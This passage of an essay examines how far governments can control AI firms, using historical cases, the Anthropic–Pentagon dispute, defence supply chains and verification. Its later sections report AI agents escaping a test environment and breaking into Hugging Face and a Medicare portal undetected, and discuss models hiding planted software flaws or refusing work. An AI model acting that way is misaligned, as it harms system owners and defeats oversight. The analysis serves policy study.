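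An AI firm might be easier or much harder to take over than an oil company. Aramco's engineers were willing to work for a new owner immediately because they wanted their salaries. If AI systems do nearly all of a firm's work, a state that gets a usable copy of the weights also gets the workforce, without having to persuade anyone to stay. If it doesn't get the weights, or if the systems refuse to work for it, it may be in Iran's position, with an industry it owns but can't operate.

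### A company with an army

The history of the East India Company suggests that a government can control a firm that has its own soldiers. Queen Elizabeth I chartered the company in 1600 to trade with Asia. By the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India with an army of about 260,000 men, by a common estimate twice the size of Britain's. The British government also needed the company, since duties on its tea imports brought in roughly a tenth of public revenue.

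Parliament took control of the Company in stages:

1. In 1773 the Company was close to bankruptcy and needed a loan of £1.4 million. Parliament agreed, but capped its dividends and appointed a governor-general with a council to oversee its territories.
2. In 1784 a board of ministers got the power to direct its political and military affairs.
3. In 1813 Parliament ended its monopoly on most trade with India, and in 1833 it made the Company stop trading altogether.
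4. In 1858, after a huge rebellion in India, the Crown took over its territories and its army.

The East India Company's army was in India and could not have marched on Westminster, so it didn't protect the Company from Parliament. The Company's directors, shareholders, warehouses and lenders were in London, and it had to ask Parliament to renew its charter every twenty years. The army's officers were also British and generally hoped to go home rich.

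An AI firm whose owners live in the country they are defying would be similarly exposed, even if its data centres were abroad. Parliament's success is less encouraging for a government that needs to act quickly, because it took 85 years. During that time many MPs owned Company stock, and the Company conquered most of India and ruled its people badly. The final takeover also met some resistance. The Company's European soldiers objected to being transferred to the Crown without their consent, and about 10,000 of them took their discharge.

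### A ban on private ownership

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the US Congress decided who could own a dangerous technology before a private industry existed that could object. The Act made all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) the property of a new Atomic Energy Commission. Private firms could not own the plants that made it, and inventors could not patent ways of making it. The government paid owners for the property it took.

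The US government used contractors to run much of its nuclear weapons program. General Electric operated the plutonium works at Hanford, Union Carbide ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. The contractors had the expertise, but one that fell out with the government could lose its contract and had no claim to the plutonium.

Congress later relaxed the ban because it wanted nuclear power stations. In 1954 it let private companies own reactors under licence, and in 1964 it let them own the fuel. The government could still close a reactor, so it kept most of its control after giving up ownership.

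A similar law for AI would work better for chips than for models. Plutonium takes an enormous plant to make and sets off radiation detectors, while anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. A state could own the most advanced chips and lease them to firms on terms that ended the lease if the firm disobeyed an order. But it would have to take the chips from some of the richest companies in the world, which already spend tens of millions of dollars on elections, and the 1946 law faced no comparable opponents.

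### China and its technology firms

China shows how quickly a state can act against a large company when courts and voters can't easily stop it. Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, was due to list its shares on 5 November 2020 and raise more than $34 billion, which would have been a record for a share listing. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. They summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing the next day.

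The authorities then made Ant restructure under the central bank's supervision. By January 2023 Ma had agreed to give up control, and his share of the votes fell from more than 50 percent to about 6. Regulators fined the group roughly $1 billion that July. The authorities never nationalised Ant, because withholding approvals it needed to do business was enough.

About a billion people used Ant's payment app, Alipay, so China depended on Ant a good deal. But it could fall back on a rival payment app and large state banks, which made a threat against Ant believable. The campaign against technology companies cut their market value by more than $1 trillion. By 2025 Xi Jinping was publicly encouraging private entrepreneurs again, and Ma was among those he invited to a meeting.

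The Chinese government has used lighter methods with AI firms. A state-backed fund has held 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary since 2021, with the right to appoint a director. Firms must register chatbots with regulators before offering them to the public. In September 2025 regulators reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. That instruction is better evidence of real power than the registration rule, because the firms had been ordering the chips and would presumably have continued.

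Firms can still try to leave. Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and in December the American company Meta agreed to buy it. The following month, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with its rules on exporting technology. Early in 2025, newspapers also reported that Chinese officials were telling leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. If AI systems did all the research, a government would have no researchers to keep from leaving, and would have to stop the systems' files from being sent abroad instead.

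These cases suggest that a state can discipline a firm without running it if the state acts early, while it has other suppliers. They don't show what would happen in an AI-run economy, because none of these firms supplied most of China's revenue or ran its army.

### When courts protect the firm from the state

Independent courts make a firm's property valuable, and they can also stop the government from taking it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to do so without Congress, and he returned the mills the same day. The steelworkers then went on strike for over seven weeks.

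Truman obeyed the Supreme Court's ruling against his seizure of the steel mills, although he still commanded the army. Congress could have given him the power he wanted, so his government was constrained but not disempowered. Still, a similar wait for Congress to act could give an AI firm time to move its models abroad.

During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho report that one court permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another that lets the Pentagon remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

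Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks the threat did serious damage whatever the courts decided. In an essay that Noahpinion quotes at length, he accepts that private companies probably shouldn't set policy for the military. But the Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and explained why. Instead it threatened Anthropic with a penalty meant for companies under the control of foreign adversaries. Ball argues that every investor in America heard that they must do business on the government's terms or lose the business. He writes that "there is no such thing as private property" if the state can take anything it says it needs for national security.

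Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, took the opposite view and predicted that technology companies would bring nationalisation on themselves if they both took people's jobs and refused to help the military. Noah Smith also sided with the state, but one of his readers pointed out that a future Democratic government could use the same label to ruin SpaceX or Palantir.

Ball's objection has a practical side that a government should care about even if it doesn't share his principles. Suppose investors want a return of r on a safe project, and think there is a probability p each year that the government will destroy or seize the firm without compensation. To break even on average they need a return R, where

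(1 + R)(1 − p) = 1 + r

If investors need a 10 percent yearly return when there is no risk of the state seizing a data centre, a 5 percent yearly chance of seizure raises the return they need to about 16 percent, and a 10 percent chance raises it to 22 percent. Many data centres would be worth building if they had to return 10 percent but not 22, so investors would build some of them in another country, out of reach of the government that made the threat.

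A state can still keep the threat. Venezuela and Saudi Arabia paid for the oil companies they took, and a government that pays a fair price raises p very little in this formula, because investors fear losing their money more than losing the firm. A law that states in advance which orders a firm must obey, and what happens if it refuses, would also frighten investors less than penalties that a minister can make up during a dispute. Ball's argument is stronger against arbitrary punishment than against Congress deciding, with compensation, that nobody may own a certain kind of machine.

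### Would property survive more capable AI?

Everything so far depends on court rulings about ownership having an effect. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that they would keep having one if AI systems became far more capable than people. In *Dos Capital*, he criticises an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel in which the descendants of people who invest well now could own galaxies. He thinks the essay implicitly assumes that AI systems would respect human property for ever. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares this to writing a claim of ownership on an index card and waving it at the sea.

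Mowshowitz also sees a problem whether or not AI systems can own property. If they can't, they will struggle to trade and the economy will work badly. If they can, they will invest better than people and end up with nearly all the capital. They might then agree to take what people had left while respecting each other's property, as powerful groups have often done to weaker ones.

If he is right, the state wouldn't gain at the owners' expense, because machines that ignored a shareholder's title would have no more reason to honour a tax bill. His doubt is therefore about whether people keep power over AI systems, and it is much weaker if the systems are aligned with people who want the law obeyed. He accepts that a government could tax capital heavily, even worldwide, if whoever held real power wanted it to.

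Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose bringing AI systems further into the property system instead. They would create a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. A public registry would record its human owners and what each of its AI agents may do, such as spend up to $10,000. Every transaction would carry a digital certificate that other businesses would have to check.

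The scheme aims to give courts something to punish. An AI system can copy itself or vanish, but it needs computing power to achieve anything, and it would hold that computing power through its A-corp. If the A-corp broke the law, a court could take its money and chips. An AI system that wanted to achieve its goals would then have a reason to obey the law, even if it didn't care about it. The registry would also give the state a new power. If officials struck an A-corp off, its certificate would fail the next check, and no law-abiding business could deal with it.

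One objection is that successful A-corps would grow rich and speed up people's loss of power. Arbel and colleagues answer that someone will receive the gains from automation even without A-corps, quite possibly a few AI companies, and that the state could tax an A-corp's assets and distribute the money. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors or limit the size of A-corps that haven't earned trust.

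How heavy the tax would have to be depends on how much faster A-corps grow. Suppose they start with 1 percent of all capital and grow by 15 percent a year, while everything else grows by 5 percent. Without a tax they would own half of all capital after about fifty years. An annual tax of 8.7 percent of their capital would keep their share at 1 percent, because

1.15 × (1 − 0.087) ≈ 1.05

The state could collect that tax most easily in the first year, when A-corps owned 1 percent of the country's capital. If it waited until they owned half, it would be taxing the companies that produced most of its revenue and probably ran the software that calculated their tax.

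## Defence contractors that buy from AI-staffed suppliers

A defence ministry that buys all its weapons from human-led companies can still depend on AI firms through those companies' suppliers. Suppose it orders 10,000 drones from a contractor with 2,000 employees and a human chief executive. The contractor buys the motors and circuit boards from an AI-staffed plant, where AI systems do nearly all the work and six people look after the building. It rents a model from an AI firm to write the software that flies the drones. The drones get their maps and updates from a commercial cloud company that uses the same model to maintain its code.

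| Tier | Who could refuse | Who would notice tampering | Time to replace (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | The directors, or staff who strike or resign | Its engineers and the ministry's inspectors | 12 months |
| Parts plant | The owner, or whoever controls its AI systems | The contractor, by testing samples | 9 months |
| Flight software | The AI firm, or the model itself | Reviewers, if anyone still reads the code | 6 months |
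| Cloud | The cloud company, or the AI firm behind its model | Security staff, who rely on logs that the model maintains | 3 months |

The ministry has a contract only with the drone company, not with the AI-staffed plant that makes the circuit boards. If the plant's owner won't supply a war he dislikes, the minister can complain to the drone company, but it is short of boards too. Many people at the drone company would have to agree before it refused to supply the ministry, and some of them would probably keep working. The plant's owner could stop production with one instruction, and he has no workers to talk him out of it. The minister could still take him to court or seize the plant, unless it was abroad.

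The AI firm could refuse by ending the rental, or by training the model in advance not to write certain kinds of software. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adds that a model might one day decide for itself that someone was using it against its values. He thinks the military might find that scarier than a refusal by the company.

Tampering gets harder to notice further down the table. The contractor can X-ray a circuit board or run a motor until it breaks, but checking software takes more work. If an engineer can carefully read 200 lines an hour, a million lines would keep thirty engineers busy for about a month, and a model that rewrote the code every week would replace it before they finished. Anthropic has a similar worry about its own code, a large and growing share of which its models write. It warns investors that a misaligned model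 could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or into the training of later models, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

AI can help with the reading too. The consultancy Booz Allen says one of its analysts used an Anthropic model to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). But if the contractor checks its flight software with the model that wrote it, it may well miss a flaw that the model has a reason to hide.

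The replacement times can also understate the delay. If the parts plant also ran on the AI firm's model and the firm withdrew it, the ministry would lose the bottom three tiers together. It could replace them in nine months if all the work went on at once. But if the new software needed a working cloud, and the plant needed the new software before it could restart, the wait would be 3 + 6 + 9 = 18 months. An army that used 500 drones a month and had 3,000 in store would run out after six months.

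### Several contractors, one model

A careful ministry would buy from three contractors, each with, say, a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year. As with robots from three suppliers, this protects the ministry only if the failures are independent. The ministry may not know that its contractors depend on the same AI firm, because it has no contract with that firm. In the table, a contractor fails whenever its AI model fails.

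| Arrangement | Chance that all three fail in the same year |
|---|---|
| Each contractor rents a different model | 0.0125% (1 in 8,000) |
| Two rent the same model and one rents another | 0.25% (1 in 400) |
| All three rent the same model | 5% (1 in 20) |

If all three contractors rent the same model, adding seven more that rent it too would leave the figure at 5 percent. Even a small shared weakness can outweigh everything else. Suppose each contractor has a 4 percent chance of failing for reasons of its own, and all three use a cloud that fails with probability 1 percent. The chance that they all fail together is

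0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04³ ≈ 1%

which is about 80 times the figure for independent contractors, though each one taken alone is as reliable as before.

Contractors could all end up using the same model without planning to. Each looks for the best model at a reasonable price, and in any given month they may well all choose the same one. The Pentagon got into a similar position without any contractors conspiring. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September 2026 that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute with its maker.

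### Why contractors don't arm a revolt

The commenter who doubted that AI firms could overthrow a government compared them with today's defence contractors, which could in theory arm a revolt but in practice can't. The comparison works for contractors as they are now, but how far it applies to AI-staffed suppliers depends on what stops today's contractors from arming one.

One restraint on defence contractors is the number of people they employ. Lockheed Martin, the largest American defence contractor, has about 120,000 employees, and any plan to turn its weapons on the government would need many of them to help and the rest to keep quiet. An AI-staffed supplier would not need that cooperation, so this restraint disappears more completely than any other.

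Contractors also have rivals. If Lockheed turned on the government, Boeing and Northrop Grumman would keep supplying the government. Rivals would still restrain an AI-staffed supplier, as long as they didn't rent the AI model it runs on.

Government inspectors work inside the big contractors' plants, and the army tests what it buys. These checks still work for motors and explosives but are much weaker for software. The same commenter concedes that armies can't verify AI products nearly as well as physical weapons, and thinks that without alignment this would rule out military use of AI, because an army couldn't use it without risking a coup. Even with aligned AI, the commenter expects military institutions to find verification hard.

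Random tests are much better at finding dud shells than at finding a fault planted in a drone's software. An inspector who fires 300 shells from a batch in which 1 percent are duds has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dud. If the drone's software misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1 percent chance of finding the fault, but whoever planted it knows which input to send. Every drone with the same software also has the same fault, whereas a dud shell affects only one shot.

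Perhaps the most important restraint is that the government takes possession of the finished weapons. Once the army has a tank, soldiers drive it, the ammunition is in the army's depots, and the manufacturer can't call it back. This works just as well for a tank built by AI systems, as long as it doesn't need the manufacturer afterwards, but modern weapons often do. The American government never bought full rights to the technical data for the F-35 fighter, so it relies on Lockheed and its suppliers for much of the upkeep, even though the aircraft are on its own airfields. A drone that downloads new software every week depends on its manufacturer much more.

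Defence contractors also depend on government money. Lockheed makes most of its sales to the American government and would go bankrupt without them. An AI firm that sells to half the economy depends less on government sales, as the Pentagon has found.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US military began using Anthropic's tools in 2024, and they were the first from an advanced AI company to be used in agencies doing classified work, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC story reprinted by MyJoyOnline. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Talks about putting its model, Claude, on the Pentagon's own AI platform broke down that September, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

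The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic later told a court that it had agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without a human decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes operational decisions, but he argued that current AI isn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials didn't think a vendor should limit lawful operations.

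By then Claude was quite heavily involved in military work. It had played a part in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. In February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply a version of Claude without restrictions (Fortune, 2026).

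On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military kept using Claude throughout the dispute, including in operations against Iran. Analysts used it with Maven, a data platform run by Palantir, to sort satellite images and drone footage and identify possible targets.

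The formal notices came on 4 March. Hegseth had used two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation before her was "illegal and baseless". Anthropic won four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's summary of her 59-page order. Lin found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public and had given it no chance to respond. Almost all the evidence for the designation dated from a two-day period. She also didn't believe that officials really feared sabotage. The day after they finalised the designation, Michael, who had written the only analysis behind it, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

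The appeals court in Washington took the other view on 25 September, by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The statute in that case covers anyone who might manipulate a system, and the majority held that it applies to what Anthropic does, whatever its reasons. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company might design Claude not to do work that the department considered necessary and within the contract, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern that models "shutting down unexpectedly" could cause important operations to fail.

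The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but other agencies can still buy it. On 5 October the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Eight days later the company asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

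Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November. The next morning, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

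### Who had power over whom

The Pentagon most wanted Claude without the two limits, but it didn't get this through a threat, a ban and a blacklist. By Dahl's measure, it had close to zero power over the decision whether to remove them.

The government had much more power over who used Claude. According to Mondaq, contractors had to certify that they weren't using it, rebuild their internal tools on other models and stop using it for proposal writing and coding. Several civilian agencies also dropped it. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

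The most striking example of the state's power was the Commerce Department's export controls on two Anthropic models in June. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company switched both off for every customer to be sure of complying. This could somewhat reassure a minister who wonders whether an AI firm would take a system offline, since Anthropic obeyed even though it was reluctant and about to sell shares. But it had other models to sell in the meantime, and the controls lasted only 18 days. Controls that lasted six months, or that covered a system the government itself couldn't do without, would be a much harder test.

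The Pentagon managed to stop using Claude, but it took 220 days from Hegseth's announcement to the day it said it had stopped, more than five weeks past its own deadline. Michael said in September that about 90 percent of the work had moved, and that everything on Maven had moved months before. The BBC's sources said that Claude was still in wide use a few weeks later and named Maven in particular. The two accounts of Maven can't both be right, and Michael had more reason than the sources to make the change sound easy. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay shows these systems are "not just plug and play".

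There is little evidence of how disruptive the change was. Palantir's technology chief said it hadn't hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*), but his company runs the platform in question. Michael said soldiers liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better. In any case, the Pentagon was switching between products that do roughly the same thing, and people still did most of the work around them. Replacing a model that also ran the parts plants and the payroll would surely take longer.

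It is also unclear how much the Pentagon gained by replacing Anthropic. OpenAI, one of the replacements, says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that is accurate, the Pentagon spent seven months getting away from two limits and now has a supplier with very similar ones. The wording may differ in ways that matter, or officials may have minded Anthropic's public defiance more than the limits, as Judge Lin thought.

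Anthropic could afford to refuse because it barely needed the contract. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, puts its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. At that rate, the whole contract was worth 0.3 percent of a year's revenue. It would have been 2.2 percent at the end of 2025, when Quartz puts the yearly rate at about $9 billion. The company's growth shows that losing the Pentagon as a customer is a weak threat against a firm this size, though the blacklist may still have done harm, since the company might have grown faster without it. Threats to its other customers, its exports and its listing were more serious, and the government tried several of them.

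Anthropic is vulnerable through its own suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029. Both suppliers belong to groups that sell to the Pentagon. Patel points out that the government could quietly require them to stop doing business with Anthropic as a condition of such contracts.

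Anthropic still had some government work. In December it began offering its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on Amazon's cloud for the American government to public-sector security teams that pass its checks, according to unwire.hk. Organisations in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months. Staff who know the systems still have to confirm each flaw and approve the repair, so if the agencies lost the model, they could still find flaws, but more slowly. If those staff left, the agencies would depend on Anthropic for their security while another part of the government called the company a security risk.

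### Would companies drop the Pentagon and keep their AI?

Patel thinks the Pentagon would lose a fight of this kind in a more automated economy. Contractors can keep Claude out of their military work today because AI is still optional. He expects AI to become part of how companies build and run everything. For example, Claude will write the code for the Amazon cloud services that the Pentagon uses, and Amazon may not know which of its products were built without Claude. If the Pentagon then told technology companies to choose between their AI provider and a contract worth a tiny fraction of their revenue, he argues, most would drop the Pentagon.

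Whether a company would do that depends on what share of its business comes from the Pentagon and how much it would lose by switching AI providers. The figures below are invented.

| Company | Yearly revenue | From the Pentagon | Lost by changing AI provider | Cheaper to drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company, with a good rival AI available | $200 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion (3%) | The Pentagon |
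| Arms maker, with a good rival AI available | $70 billion | $50 billion | $2 billion (3%) | The AI provider |
| Arms maker, with no comparable AI available | $70 billion | $50 billion | $56 billion (80%) | The Pentagon |

Patel is probably right about the cloud company. Once all the computers are running, Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, and SpaceXAI's owners would think hard before giving that up to please the Pentagon. He is wrong about the arms maker unless it has no other AI it could use. In that case, even a company that makes most of its money from the Pentagon would be better off giving up its Pentagon business than its AI, and the Pentagon would have nobody to build its weapons.

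So far nobody has had to make the choice. Anthropic argued from the start that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and the government conceded in court that Hegseth couldn't ban all business between contractors and the company. Contractors mostly rebuilt their tools instead of giving up military work, which suggests that changing providers was still fairly cheap in 2026.

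A company that stops selling to the Pentagon still needs permits, courts and a bank account, so the argument is also wrong to treat the Pentagon as just another customer. Patel himself concludes from the dispute that the government has far more leverage over private companies than people had realised, including through power permits and antitrust cases. He is more afraid of the state abusing that leverage than losing it. A government could let Amazon end its military contracts and then use that leverage against it.

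Patel objects to threatening Anthropic with ruin, but he doesn't think Hegseth was wrong to want a different supplier. He says he would probably have refused Anthropic's terms too, because an army can't let a private company hold a kill switch over technology the army relies on. Ben Thompson compares AI to nuclear weapons. Patel answers that AI is more like industrialisation than a bomb, and that the government had half a dozen other companies to buy from. His answer would fail if only one company could build the systems an army needs.

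To illustrate the kill switch, Patel imagines Elon Musk selling SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, to the military but keeping the right to cancel if he thinks a war lacks congressional approval. Something similar had already happened in Ukraine.

### Starlink in Ukraine

As Russia invaded in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. Ukraine's digital minister publicly asked Elon Musk for help, and the first Starlink terminals arrived within days. Ukrainian units soon used them to direct artillery, fly drones and talk to headquarters.

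In September 2022 Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with unmanned boats steered through Starlink. The service didn't work there, and Elon Musk turned down an urgent request to extend it. He later said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In October he said the company couldn't keep paying for Ukraine's service indefinitely, then changed his mind. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced that it had bought Starlink service for Ukraine under contract.

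Musk's control of Starlink let him decide where Ukraine could use its own boats during the war, which is one of the clearest cases of a supplier having power over an army. Ukraine couldn't do without the service, and it couldn't switch to another network because nobody else had enough satellites and cheap terminals.

Ukraine's experience with SpaceX is much weaker evidence that the company had power over its own government. Ukraine had no formal authority over an American company, and its police could not reach the company's offices. The United States had both formal authority and police with access, and it settled part of the problem by signing a contract. In an AI-run economy, most countries would probably be in Ukraine's position, relying on AI firms under another government's jurisdiction. Their ministers might have to worry about that government at least as much as the firm.

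### What a ministry could do about it

Michael's answer to the Pentagon's mistake is to buy several models. Suppose a ministry spends $1 billion a year on AI and moves a fifth of the work to a second supplier that charges 25 percent more. For an extra $50 million a year, it gets a supplier whose staff already have security clearance and whose model already works with its systems, so a change might take weeks instead of seven months. The ministry would have to ask all its contractors which models they and their suppliers rent, or it might pay the $50 million and still have only one source. Having several suppliers doesn't help if they all refuse for the same reason. For example, if every leading AI firm had a rule against autonomous weapons, an army that wanted them would have to look elsewhere.

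A government could run a model on its own computers with its own engineers. An AI firm can't cut off a model it doesn't host, or change it overnight. But the model would keep the restrictions the firm trained into it, and any hidden fault, until the engineers found a way to remove them. It would also become outdated. Patel expects free models to match the best ones of early 2027 by late that year or during 2028, so a government willing to be about a year behind might not need any firm's permission. That would be good enough for payroll and probably for spare parts, but a year's lag could be far too much in a war against a country with the newest systems.

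Compulsory orders work best when a government wants more of something that a company already makes. The American government used the Defense Production Act during the Covid pandemic to get protective equipment and vaccines, and officials could easily check how much was delivered. Hegseth wanted a new version of Claude from a company that objected to making it. Even if Anthropic had obeyed, the Pentagon would have had to trust an unwilling supplier to train a model that officials couldn't fully test. It is hard to see how they could trust the company with that while also calling it a risk to the supply chain. A compulsory order would be much more useful for getting another 5,000 motors from an AI-staffed parts plant, so long as the owner controlled the machines and the police could reach him.

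Governments used to make many of their own weapons. The Springfield Armory in Massachusetts made rifles for the American army from the 1790s until 1968, and the army still owns ammunition plants that private companies run for it. A state arsenal would remove the parts plant's owner from the supply chain, but if it rented its model from the same AI firm as everyone else, that firm could still stop its machines. An arsenal makes the state less dependent only if it runs on a model the state holds or is staffed by people.

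State-run arms production would probably also be slower and more expensive than private industry, and a ministry that tried to make everything itself could end up with a weaker army than its neighbours. But a small arsenal that could supply the police and a few brigades would give the state something to fall back on in a dispute with its suppliers at home, even if it couldn't supply a foreign war.

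The ministry can arrange all of this more easily before it signs a contract, while the contractors are still competing for the order. It could require the winner to run for one week every year on a different model and a different cloud, with the original ones disconnected. The first week would probably go badly, but the ministry would learn how long a replacement takes while it still had a six-month supply of drones.

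## Whether the state can see and check what the systems do

An order to an AI firm works only if the firm controls the system and the state can tell whether the firm obeyed. Suppose a firm's directors accept a minister's order to take a system offline for six months, and their lawyers send her a certificate that it is offline. She has only the firm's word for that. The directors may not know much more than she does if they rely on other AI systems to monitor what is running.

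| | The firm controls the system | The firm has lost control of the system |
|---|---|---|
| The state can check | The order works, or the state catches the firm cheating | The state learns that the order has failed and can try to cut the power |
| The state can't check | The firm can cheat | The system may keep running without the minister or the directors knowing |

Fines don't easily make up for poor checking. In the invented example of a raid on a data centre, a six-month closure cost the firm $48 billion. If the firm could secretly keep the system running with a one in ten chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $480 billion to make obeying cheaper. With a 60 percent chance of getting caught, it would have to exceed only $80 billion. No fine would help if the directors wrongly believed they had already switched the system off.

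### Two break-ins in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing a large group of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

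American authorities could question both companies and demand their records, since both are in the United States. But officials could not have stopped the attack even with complete power over OpenAI's directors, because the company didn't know it was under way.

OpenAI then searched its old records for similar behaviour and found an earlier break-in, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. In June, an agent researching medical spending had got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The dates below come from documents that the government gave to parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. They are in Australian time, so other accounts put the break-in a day earlier.

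| What happened | Date | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
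| The prime minister's office hears about it | 19 September | 92 |

A law that made OpenAI report the break-in within a day of recording it would have cut about 28 days from the 88 that passed before the portal closed. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the break-in. Services Australia hadn't noticed it either. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the break-in might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

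Australia could protect its own computers, but it had little power over OpenAI. The government closed the portal, set up a taskforce and arranged a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco for five days later. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the break-in without mutual agreement. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Sam Altman declined to appear at the hearing and sent Kwon, who apologised. Federal police had opened no investigation by November because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

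The damage was small, and OpenAI's directors had nothing to gain from medical statistics, so the case helps separate the two kinds of power. OpenAI's system did something the company hadn't intended, and for nearly two months neither the company nor the Australian government knew.

OpenAI has since improved. Kwon said that the company now monitors training tests in real time, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use, and that it had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is far faster than the earlier 83 days. But the alarm evidently didn't prevent the hack, and only OpenAI can say how many others the alarm has missed.

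### What governments can demand and what firms have promised

The European Commission has some of the broadest binding powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue, which would be about $2 billion for a company the size of Anthropic. A firm that would lose $48 billion by obeying a shutdown order might pay the fine instead, so the power to take a model off the market matters more.

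These rules deal mainly with models that companies offer to customers. Both break-ins happened during in-house tests, and the model that opened the Medicare files was unreleased. It is less clear how far the Commission's powers extend to models at that stage.

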